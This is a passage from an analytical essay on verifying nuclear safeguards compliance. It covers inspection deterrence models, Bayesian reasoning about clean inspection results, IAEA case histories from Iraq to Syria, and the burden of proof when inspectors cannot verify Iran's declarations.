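Rudolf Avenhaus, a German mathematician, and colleagues including Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir extended these games to inspections with measurement errors. Announcing a strategy can still secure compliance, but if it works perfectly, every alarm is false because nobody is cheating. Inspectors must follow up the alarms anyway, since the state would cheat if they stopped. Avenhaus and others also studied how often to draw up material accounts. If only the total loss matters, one balance for the whole period gives the best chance of detecting it, because a thief can spread the loss thinly over monthly balances. Monthly balances give earlier warning, so inspectors may have to accept a lower chance of detection in order to detect losses sooner.

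An announcement works only if the state believes it. Inspectors cannot commit to much if their budget could disappear or the state could turn them away. Krass also suggested that some secrecy could make a potential violator more cautious, because it would not know how much the watchers can see. That helps if a government overestimates the watchers, but a government that underestimates them might cheat when knowing the true odds of detection would have stopped it. Krass still thought that governments had kept far too much secret and had left the public to judge verification from leaks and guesswork.

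### Iklé's question

The deterrence formula contains a loss, *L*, that inspectors do not control. Fred Iklé, who later ran the agency that Foster headed in 1968, centred his criticism on this. In his RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

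Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé divided military responses to a detected violation into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured side to the position it would have been in without the treaty, for example by resuming the tests it had given up. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé thought restorative measures would deter poorly, because the violator could tell its rival "heads you lose, tails we're even".

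In the formula, a purely restorative response makes *L* zero and raises the threshold to 1. Even the 90 per cent chance of detection at the plutonium store would then not deter the state, since it would lose nothing if inspectors caught it.

A punitive response also hurts the injured side. Iklé wrote that governments must show in advance that they are ready for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and risking a sharper arms race. He doubted they would keep this up. The injured country might have other policies it did not want to endanger, and he thought world opinion was weak because people soon forgot. He expected economic and political sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

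A violator may therefore discount the threat. Suppose it expects governments to punish only one in five detected thefts. With a 0.9 chance of detection, its chance of punishment for stealing from the store is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the declared route is viable again. Better seals and cameras would hardly help, because even perfect detection would only raise the chance of punishment to the threshold.

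Iklé was somewhat too pessimistic. Roberts describes the standing bodies, Security Council powers and sanctions that governments developed over the following 40 years. He reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, thought sanctions had been instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders. But Roberts also found a difficulty that Iklé had not foreseen. When a treaty has many members, a particular violation may not endanger most of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. According to a working paper published by Deep Cuts, an arms control commission, effective response is probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

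The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP 2026) argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. This may explain some cases, but in January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a long list of alleged Soviet violations, as Krass recounts in *Technology and politics*. More of the evidence fits Roberts's explanation that countries hesitate to take on the burden of enforcing a rule whose breach does not threaten them.

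Iklé's objection applies to only one of the two uses of a detection probability. Governments that would never punish a violation can still learn from a clean result, because Bayes' rule does not contain *L*. But they should start from a higher prior probability of violation, since a state that expects no punishment has less reason to comply.

### Who chooses the prior

The 10 per cent suspicion in the example is an assumption. A government might start by counting how many states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have broken them, but that count omits any that nobody caught. It could then adjust the figure using intelligence about the particular state, such as the State Department's five indicators of a weapons purpose. Evidence of purpose can therefore determine the prior, so people who stress purpose and people who stress odds disagree less than they seem to. But governments with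 different intelligence, or different feelings about the state, will choose different figures.

| Suspicion before inspection | After a clean result, if detection is 0.9 | After a clean result, if detection is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 47.4% |

Strong inspection brings the estimates of the three governments in the table closer together. After a clean result with a detection probability of 0.9, even the most suspicious government puts the chance of cheating below 10 per cent, whereas with a probability of 0.1, all three barely change their estimates. A state with hostile neighbours therefore has more to gain from strong inspection than one whose neighbours already trust it.

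Krass was less hopeful that evidence would bring governments together. He thought states, like people, tend to use evidence to reinforce attitudes they already hold. His main example was SALT, the American-Soviet agreements on strategic arms from the 1970s. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance, while the Reagan administration emphatically rejected the agreements based on the same evidence. Bayes' rule allows people with different priors to reach different conclusions from the same facts, but not to count only the facts they like. We cannot tell from the rule whether the administrations had different priors or used the evidence selectively.

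The IAEA originally avoided the problem by making the same assumptions about every state. Rosenthal and colleagues list them: the probability of diversion is not zero, the state may try to conceal it, and the state could turn the material into a weapon even if the available information suggests otherwise. The agency must not discriminate, so it could hardly announce that it thought one member more likely to cheat than another. But these assumptions only put the prior probability of diversion above zero. To calculate how likely it is that a state is complying after a clean result, each government still has to supply its own figure for the prior.

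The detection probability may be no firmer. At the store, inspectors can count the containers, test their instruments and work out *D* with some confidence, but they have no list of secret sites to sample from. The figure of 0.1 for a secret plant is a guess about a search that combines satellite images, trade records, informants and luck, and an estimate of 0.4 would be hard to refute. Critics can reasonably say that presenting this guess as a number makes a political judgement look like a measurement.

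A government can reduce that danger by working backwards from the level of suspicion it will accept. If it starts with a 10 per cent suspicion and wants to get below 2 per cent before it calls a state compliant, it needs a detection probability of at least 0.82, for secret sites as well as declared ones. It can then ask the inspectors whether they believe they would find four out of five secret plants, and why. For declared stores, they could answer from trials with dummy containers. For secret plants, the best available check is how often inspectors found the ones that later came to light.

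## What the record of nuclear inspections shows

Several states did secret nuclear work while the IAEA was inspecting the material they had declared. Most of that work later came to light, so readers can compare the agency's reports with the facts. The seven cases below differ in seriousness. South Africa had dismantled its weapons before full inspection began, and the secret work in South Korea and Egypt consisted of laboratory experiments.

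| Case | What inspectors could see | What the IAEA reported | What proved true | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared material and plants | Declared material in order | A large weapons programme alongside it | Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Declared plants, with plutonium samples | Samples did not fit the declaration | More plutonium separated than declared | Laboratory analysis and tips from governments |
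| South Africa after 1991 | Plants, records and staff | No evidence of missing material | Six bombs built and dismantled | The government's announcement in 1993 |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Declared material, then whatever inspectors asked for | A breach of the safeguards agreement | An early weapons programme | Secret talks with the United States and Britain |
| Syria | Declared material, and the bombed site once | "Very likely" a reactor (2011) | A nearly complete reactor and 73 tonnes of uranium | Israel's air strike, then a new government |
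| South Korea, 2004 | Declared material, then the laboratories | Failures to report | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | The state's own disclosure |
| Egypt, 2004–05 | Declared material, then the laboratories | Repeated failures to report | Undeclared material and irradiation experiments | Published papers that pointed to the work |

### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, mainly research reactor fuel, and correctly found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to produce highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that some of this work went on in buildings next to the declared ones.

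Baker also collects experts' explanations of why the negotiators of the model safeguards agreement left such a gap. According to the experts, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They also thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle, that governments would not accept inspectors with wide access, and that the IAEA had no good way of finding hidden plants. Baker warns that the experts cite little evidence for these explanations. In any case, intelligence agencies did not expose Iraq's secret plants before the war.

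Iraq is the strongest case against Joyner's view that inspectors should check only declared material, because it could have passed that check every year until it had a bomb. The case is also a problem for people who judge compliance by purpose. Front companies and hidden plants are evidence of purpose, but other governments can weigh that evidence only if they know about it.

Iraq's declared material was less secure than the clean reports suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war stopped the work. Wohlstetter had warned of a similar danger in 1976, that a state could keep bomb material under inspection until it was ready to use it.

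### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. The government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but samples that inspectors took at the declared plant during the first inspections suggested it had done so more than once.

A laboratory can estimate when someone chemically separated plutonium by measuring the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in a sample. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, and more then builds up at a known rate. If samples from one plant give several dates, the operator has separated plutonium several times.

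The IAEA still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had. Tips from other governments helped it conclude that North Korea was probably hiding facilities as well, and it sought a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board found it in non-compliance. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Belfer Center says this was not a failure of safeguards, since inspections had barely begun when they exposed the false declaration.

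That is fair as a judgement of the inspectors. The case is good evidence that inspection has some chance of catching a violation, and it confirms Iklé's worry that catching one may not be enough. It also gives Joyner's position some support, because inspectors found the discrepancy by checking whether a declaration was correct, though they could not resolve it at the declared plant.

### South Africa after 1991

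South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Its declaration listed the uranium from the weapons but did not mention the weapons themselves. Inspectors examined the plants and their records and found no evidence that the list of material was incomplete. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993, and the government then let the IAEA question the programme's staff and examine what remained.

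To check the declaration, inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium a plant had produced over many years before they arrived. The plant's feed, product and waste are related by a simple balance of uranium-235:

product = feed × (feed enrichment − waste enrichment) / (product enrichment − waste enrichment)

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into 90 per cent enriched product. If its waste averages 0.30 per cent uranium-235, it has made about 458 kg of product. If the waste averages 0.35 per cent, it has made about 403 kg. The difference contains about 50 kg of uranium-235, enough for two bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. The example is invented, but it shows why a small error in measuring old waste matters so much, and why inspectors needed the operating records and the people who kept them.

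The IAEA concluded that South Africa's declared stock of enriched uranium was consistent with what its enrichment plant could have produced. This is the strongest evidence that wide inspection can establish compliance. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the government had already given up its weapons and had good reason to want the agency to believe it.

The first clean result is more troubling because inspectors were right about the uranium for well over a year without officially knowing that it came from bombs. This gives supporters of the purpose test a strong example of how little the accounts reveal about what material is for. But by then the purpose had changed even though the uranium was the same, so a government that judged South Africa by its earlier purpose would have been wrong about its current one.

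### Libya

Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had worked on nuclear weapons for years. During secret talks with the United States and Britain, it had agreed to stop this work, and the two countries then shared their intelligence with the IAEA. Inspectors working under Libya's comprehensive safeguards agreement had not noticed the programme.

The agency's head reported the breach to the Board in February 2004, and in March the Board found Libya in non-compliance. The Board reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for putting things right. The United States then ended sanctions, France discussed nuclear cooperation, and Libya took a seat on the Security Council in January 2008. By September of that year, the IAEA was satisfied enough to treat Libya as a routine case. Goldschmidt (2009), who had headed the agency's safeguards department,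 uses these events in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* to show that a finding of non-compliance need not lead to punishment.

Libya's clean inspection results before it admitted its weapons programme were no more reliable than Iraq's, so Libya is also evidence against presuming compliance from checks on declared material. Inspection worked much better after the admission. Libya gave prompt access to places, documents and people beyond what even the Additional Protocol required, and the agency could verify that the programme had ended. Libya therefore supports the view that wide inspection can establish compliance, but only for the period after other governments had persuaded it to admit the programme.

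### Syria's destroyed reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Deir al-Zor, in eastern Syria. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared and covered the site, let IAEA inspectors visit once, and refused further access. The inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium. Goldschmidt thought the IAEA's Board should have demanded access in November 2008 and moved to a special inspection if Syria had not complied within 30 days. The IAEA never asked for a special inspection. In 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance.

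Israel had known about the reactor but had not told the IAEA. According to the Belfer Center, it did not want its security to depend on an uncertain process in the IAEA and the Security Council, having seen how long the IAEA Board took to deal with Iran. Another concern was what the Center calls "safeguarded proliferation". If the IAEA had learned of the reactor, Syria might have declared it, operated it under inspection, and kept the option of using the reactor's plutonium later. Country B's stockpile presents the same problem.

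The rest came out only after the overthrow of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government granted the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* describes the agreement as covering four locations. That September, the agency reported that samples from one of three places linked to the reactor contained many particles of processed uranium, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2025).

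The largest discovery came after Syria itself told the IAEA about a further site in a letter of 17 July 2026. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 of them in fuel rods. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it. Natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb, but a reactor can turn some of it into plutonium. Syria had hidden more than seven times the IAEA's planning figure of 10 tonnes, the amount of natural uranium that inspectors are supposed to be able to detect.

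This case should worry people who rely on wide inspection, because access helps only if somebody knows where to look. Inspectors had a cooperative government and more than a year of access to the suspected sites, but they still learned of the store from a letter.

In its report of 1 September 2026, the agency said it was "able to establish" that the former authorities had failed to declare material, facilities and activities, including the reactor and a plant that made its fuel. Press accounts of this confidential report differ on how firm its finding on the reactor was. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* quotes it as "very likely", the same wording as in 2011, while Al-Monitor (2026) describes the finding as confirmed. Either way, inspection had established a breach about 19 years after the bombing, under a different government.

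The agency did not establish the purpose of Syria's reactor. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons and that Syria had nearly finished building it. But he said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", according to Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*. Other governments need not withhold judgment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear activities* (2026) reports that inspectors also visited places intended for reprocessing. A hidden reactor of that kind, with reprocessing planned, fits the State Department's indicators of a weapons purpose well.

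On 9 September the Board agreed by consensus to end the finding of non-compliance. In *Syria*, the British statement to the meeting, Farrey (2026) supported the decision but noted that the origin of the material was still unexplained and that Syria had not yet brought an Additional Protocol into force. Excavation at the reactor was also continuing.

This seems somewhat early by the standard Carlson set out in *Defining Noncompliance* in 2009, when he headed Australia's safeguards office. He argued that correcting the known violations is not enough, because their discovery raises the possibility of others. He expected that a long period of further verification might be needed first. The Board's defenders can answer that its 2011 finding concerned particular failures, which Syria had now disclosed, and that the resolution asks Grossi to keep reporting. It would also be odd to keep treating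 a new government as the violator while it was digging up the evidence.

### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea told the IAEA in 2004 that scientists at its atomic energy institute had carried out undeclared experiments. The scientists had enriched uranium with lasers, made uranium metal and separated a little plutonium. The government said it had not authorised the experiments and had discovered them that June while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Goldschmidt recounts that the agency also reported early actions by South Korea that one could read as attempts to hide past failures.

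In Egypt's case, the agency came across published documents that suggested unreported nuclear work. Egypt had not declared 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in making uranium metal), 3 kg of uranium metal, some thorium, and fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. In experiments from 1990 to 2003, it had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt blamed a lack of clarity about its obligations. Baker credits the Additional Protocol with helping to uncover both countries' activities, but Egypt had not accepted the protocol.

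The Board did not find either country non-compliant. It endorsed its chairman's summaries, which encouraged them to keep cooperating. Goldschmidt calls these decisions unfortunate precedents. He thinks that undeclared material and experiments over many years are plainly non-compliance, however small the quantities, and he notes that the Board had not treated comparable amounts in Iran as trivial. He suspects politics influenced the decisions, since South Korea was then involved in the talks on North Korea's weapons. He proposes that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the agency says otherwise. The Board could still add that the state had cooperated, as it did with Libya.

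Carlson considers this too rigid. He argues that the Board has to judge whether a breach matters for the spread of nuclear weapons, because otherwise it would send trivial cases to the Security Council. He compares seven states on five factors, including evidence of a weapons purpose, plans to produce more fissile material, and obstruction of inspectors. He marks South Korea and Egypt "yes" on only one, undeclared production of fissile material, although he notes that Egypt had not separated any. Cooperation alone would not explain the Board's leniency toward them, because Romania did not obstruct inspectors either, and the Board found it in non-compliance in 1992.

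Carlson's distinction is sensible, and it suggests that the Board's practice is closer to the purpose test than its formal rules imply. But Goldschmidt is right about the drawback. If a state counts as compliant until the Board finds otherwise, South Korea and Egypt complied throughout, even though the agency had listed what they failed to declare. The inspectors' reports are therefore a better guide to how often states cheat than the Board's findings, which omit both cases.

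Both cases support inspection that goes beyond declared material. South Korea appears to have made its disclosure because it had a new duty to report more, and for 2007 the agency was able to conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. In Egypt, analysts looked for what the declaration had left out, which Joyner says they have no general mandate to do.

### Declared plants and secret ones

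Baker finds no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iraq's crash programme comes closest to being an exception. The record on secret plants is much worse, since Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built them without inspectors noticing.

This is what we would expect from the example of the plutonium store. But the lack of diversion is weaker evidence than it looks, because most states with declared plants probably never wanted a bomb, and many that did had little declared material suitable for one. Inspectors have therefore had few chances to catch a state determined to divert material from a declared plant, and the record cannot confirm that inspections meet the IAEA's target of a 90 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

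Five states with comprehensive agreements are known to have hidden major nuclear facilities or plutonium production: Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. Inspectors exposed the deception early only in North Korea, and they had help. This gives a rough detection rate of 20 per cent for secret programmes. By Bayes' rule, a clean result at that rate would lower the estimated probability of a secret programme from 10 per cent to only about 8 per cent.

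However, five cases are far too few to establish the detection rate. Inspectors who detect half of all secret programmes would catch at most one out of five about 19 per cent of the time. Inspectors who detect only one in twenty would catch at least one out of five about 23 per cent of the time. The count is therefore compatible with both fairly good and nearly useless inspection. It also provides little evidence about inspection under the Additional Protocol, which none of the five had in force when its secret work came to light.

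### Intelligence and cooperation

Baker divides the search for secret plants into finding a suspicious site and then discovering what is there. He considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding sites, because the IAEA has no comparable method of its own. Inspectors are better at discovering what a site contains, and their findings carry more weight abroad than the word of a rival government. The Belfer Center likewise says that safeguards can "get under the roof" of a site that intelligence has identified.

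Inspectors' reliance on foreign intelligence can fail in three ways. Intelligence agencies may not know about a secret program, as in Iraq before 1991. They may know and not tell inspectors, as Israel did with Syria. They may also be wrong, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq in 2003. The chance that inspectors will find a secret plant therefore depends partly on what foreign governments know and whether they share it.

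Cooperation made an even larger difference. South Africa, Libya and Syria after Assad opened their sites, and inspectors could reconstruct much of what had happened. North Korea and Assad's Syria refused, so inspectors had strong evidence that a declaration was false but no full account of what had happened. The Belfer Center concludes that the IAEA can definitively resolve suspicions about a state if the state cooperates.

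That proviso removes much of the reassurance. The states that cooperated most had already changed their policy or their government, so inspection established compliance in the states with the least left to hide. South Africa's silence about its bombs also shows that a state can cooperate without being candid. The Center accepts that a state with nothing to hide may refuse to cooperate because it thinks Western powers have too much influence over the agency.

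### What is missing from the record

The record can include only programmes that somebody discovered or confessed to. If there were others, inspectors missed them too, and the true detection rate is lower than the rate among known cases. Two undiscovered programmes would lower the rate from one in five to one in seven.

Baker gives two reasons to think few programmes remain hidden. Governments often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, neither of which works well in secret, so they have a motive to reveal a success. Changes of leadership also bring old programmes to light, as happened in Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Africa. Both reasons are plausible, but the first applies mainly to finished weapons. A government that did some enrichment research in the 1980s and dropped it would gain nothing by disclosing it. South Africa kept even its finished bombs secret until after it had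 dismantled them.

The record also omits states that inspection deterred, which makes inspectors look less effective. A government that considers a secret plant but drops the idea because it expects the agency to find it leaves no case to count. Governments that go ahead expect to succeed, so the known cases are probably harder to detect than average. The Belfer Center says that many states were exploring a weapons option before the treaty, and that some remained interested until the safeguards system was well established. That timing is consistent with deterrence, but security guarantees and a loss of interest in the bomb could also explain it.

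The Additional Protocol remains largely untested. Baker finds only one state, Iran, that pursued weapons while applying it. It is unclear how much time passed between Iran's undeclared work and the inspectors' discovery of its traces.

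## Who must prove what when inspectors cannot verify

Inspectors sometimes finish their work without establishing whether a country has complied. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared uranium, according to the text quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. He did not report that Iran had diverted any. Other governments had to decide how to treat a country when their own inspectors could not tell whether it was complying.

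Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof. The side that bears the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard is how strong the evidence must be before a court treats a claim as established. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden and has to meet a very high standard, while a taxpayer who claims a deduction usually has to produce the receipts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets neither a burden nor a standard, but the model safeguards agreement has provisions relevant to both.

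### Acting without proof

Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material that should be under safeguards. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022) explains the clause using a history of the negotiations that American participants prepared in 1984. The negotiators doubted that inspectors would often be able to prove diversion, so they let the Board act on unresolved suspicion. They also wanted to protect states from trivial charges. Before it acts, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

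Paragraph 28 also helps inspectors, because it defines their objective as detecting diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown". If 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, they do not have to show that it went into a bomb. But Carlson argues that the Board cannot infer diversion merely from not knowing the purpose. It needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. Lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and Carlson describes it as the usual one in international fact-finding. The Board must also investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

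That standard suits a finding that a state has diverted material. It suits paragraph 19 less well, which is meant for cases where the Board cannot make that finding. In those cases Carlson requires only "sufficient suspicion" and does not say how much is sufficient. In the earlier example of 1,000 states, a first alarm raised the chance of a violation to about 37 per cent. The Board could not find diversion on the balance of probabilities, but it might still report a state that refused to explain the alarm.

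Taken literally, paragraph 19 would cover far too many states. For 95 countries, the IAEA's conclusion for 2025 covered only declared material. If paragraph 19 extends to undeclared material, as Carlson thinks, the IAEA could not fully verify non-diversion in any of them. The Board does not report them all, and doing so would be absurd. It has acted on specific problems, such as an admission, a sample that did not match the state's declaration, or a refused visit.

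### Undeclared material and the burden on the state

If inspectors find uranium that a state never declared, Carlson would presume that the failure to declare it may be part of a plan to divert material, and would leave it to the state to satisfy the IAEA that it is not. The Board would then weigh the state's explanation against the amount and quality of the material, how it might fit a route to a bomb, and any signs of weapons research. The explanation might be that the state misunderstood its obligations, or that its regulator was badly trained or too close to the scientists it supervised. Carlson finds all of these problems in South Korea and Egypt, which helps to explain why the Board did not find them non-compliant. He thinks the presumption of diversion would be compelling if inspectors found a secret enrichment plant.

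Putting this burden on the state is reasonable because the state usually knows why it failed to declare something. But the rule can be unfair to a government that has lost the records or inherited the problem from its predecessors, since it may be telling the truth when it says it does not know.

Under Goldschmidt's stricter rule, a special report on a state would count as a report of non-compliance unless the agency said otherwise. This would give the Board less discretion than Carlson wants. Protecting a friendly government would be harder, but there would also be more findings about laboratory experiments that never threatened anyone.

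Other governments can easily mistake a finding of non-compliance for proof of a weapons programme, although the Board may have found only that a state failed to report material or to cooperate. Carlson explains that a state which refuses to cooperate commits a serious breach even if the IAEA never learns whether it diverted anything. Board members who expect other governments to make this mistake have a reason to avoid the term "non-compliance" when a state's offence looks minor. Goldschmidt has proposed that the Security Council agree in advance to give inspectors wider access in any state found non-compliant. That would make his rule more workable, since a finding would lead to more inspection before anyone discussed punishment.

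### Four statements about a state

Governments often argue as if a state must be either compliant or non-compliant. Inspectors' reports can support four different statements.

| Statement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Good evidence shows that the state kept its obligations | South Africa's uranium, after the IAEA had examined its former weapons programme |
| Not shown to be non-compliant | Inspectors made the checks open to them, and nobody has established a breach | Most states without an Additional Protocol |
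| Not verifiable | Inspectors lack the information or access they need to judge | Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025 |
| Non-compliant | The Board has found a serious breach | Iran's failure to explain traces of undeclared uranium |

Iran appears twice because the two statements about it concern different obligations. A state can break one obligation while inspectors are unable to tell whether it is meeting another.

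Breaking a rule does not always lead to a finding of non-compliance. In March 2007 Iran stopped applying a rule that required it to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. It then withheld design information about a reactor at Arak. Kerr recounts that the IAEA's legal adviser called this "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but found it difficult to conclude that this in itself amounted to non-compliance. When Iran disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, the IAEA Board also called the late notice "inconsistent with" the rules but made no formal finding of non-compliance.

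### Iraq, 2002–03

People confused the four statements with one another in the months before the invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared some of its weapons and secretly destroyed others in the summer of 1991. No inspectors were present and Iraq kept poor records, so it was later very hard to show what it had destroyed. Inspectors left the country in December 1998.

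In Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, the Security Council declared that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes, and inspectors could go anywhere without notice. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. Iraq therefore had to account for its old weapons whether or not inspectors could show that it still had them.

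Iraq submitted a weapons declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002. Hans Blix, who headed the UN commission for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, described some of the gaps to the Security Council on 27 January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had destroyed 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but Blix found no convincing evidence that it had.

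Blix described the chemical agent as "unaccounted for". Like material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, the quantity was the difference between two numbers, either of which could be wrong. Nobody had seen the 6,500 bombs. In February Blix warned the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the agent existed, though he said the possibility could not be excluded. On 7 March he estimated that the remaining disarmament work would take months.

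The IAEA, which dealt with nuclear weapons, could say more. Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council the same day that, after three months of inspections, the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Such a programme would have needed plants and specialised equipment that inspectors could look for, whereas old bombs or containers of anthrax might have been in any warehouse.

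The American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. They invaded on 20 March without a further Council resolution, two days after the inspectors left. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The team found a few old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended and had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

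Iraq failed to meet its burden of proof even though the stockpiles did not exist. The UN Security Council could lawfully require Iraq to account for every bomb and count a failure to do so against it. But that failure made it more likely that the bombs existed only if a country without them would probably have produced better evidence. Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses, so it would have struggled to prove their destruction whether or not it had kept others.

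Supporters of the resolution can answer that Iraq had created the problem. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, lied to inspectors for years, and controlled the people and documents that might have settled the matter. These are good reasons to put the burden of proof on Iraq and to continue inspections until it had met that burden, but much weaker reasons to tell the public that the weapons existed.

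### Iran before the strikes

Iran's record has fitted each of the four statements at some time since 2002. When an exile group disclosed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002, nobody had publicly established a breach. Inspectors visited the sites the following February and later found more hidden work, as Kerr recounts in a September 2026 update of his report. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, and the Board decided not to report Iran to the Security Council.

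Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. The Board first found Iran non-compliant on 24 September, but gave it more time. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after Iran had announced that it would restart research on centrifuges. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on the programme, four of which imposed restrictions on Iran.

By the middle of 2008 Iran and the IAEA had settled most of the questions about Iran's past, but not those about suspected work on a warhead. Iran said some of the documents were not authentic. It also worried that answering would expose secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles. The IAEA offered ways to protect those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information the agency wanted. Ten meetings between January 2012 and May 2013 failed to settle the matter.

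The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other governments restricted Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran and the IAEA also agreed on a timetable for closing old questions about the programme. That December, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, reported his assessment that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. He assessed that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and said the agency had no credible indications of it after 2009. The IAEA had in effect rejected Iran's longstanding denial that it had ever worked on nuclear weapons.

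The Board closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December 2015 and made no new finding of non-compliance, but this did not establish that Iran had complied before 2015. Governments had accepted an incomplete account of Iran's past activities in exchange for an agreement that let inspectors watch its centrifuges and uranium much more closely. The bargain was defensible, given that gain and the difficulty of reconstructing old warhead studies.

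Official reports confirmed that Iran then kept to the new limits until July 2019, when it began to exceed them. The United States had left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring that the agreement had provided. Cameras kept recording for a time, and Iran held the data, which the IAEA was to receive if Iran returned to the agreement. In June 2022 the agency removed the cameras at Iran's request.

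After that removal, the IAEA lost its continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had built, and Grossi reported in June 2026 that the agency could not restore it. Inspectors who lose track of a declared stock of uranium may be able to find it and weigh it again, but they cannot count centrifuges that a workshop made years earlier and that Iran may since have moved, broken or installed in a hidden plant.

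The IAEA was also still asking about the man-made uranium particles from undeclared places. By May 2023 it had accepted a possible explanation for one of the three places. That September, Iran wrote that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the source of the particles at the other two, and suggested sabotage. In February 2024 Iran corrected its uranium accounts to resolve a separate discrepancy, but it withdrew the correction in October, so the discrepancy returned. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly either not answered or given answers that were not technically credible, and had "sought to sanitize the locations".

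This case strongly supports Carlson's shift of the burden of proof. The IAEA had found undeclared uranium and asked Iran a specific question about it, and Iran had several years to answer. Even if Iran did not know where the particles came from, that would not explain why the sites were cleaned. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but it did not find that Iran was building a weapon.

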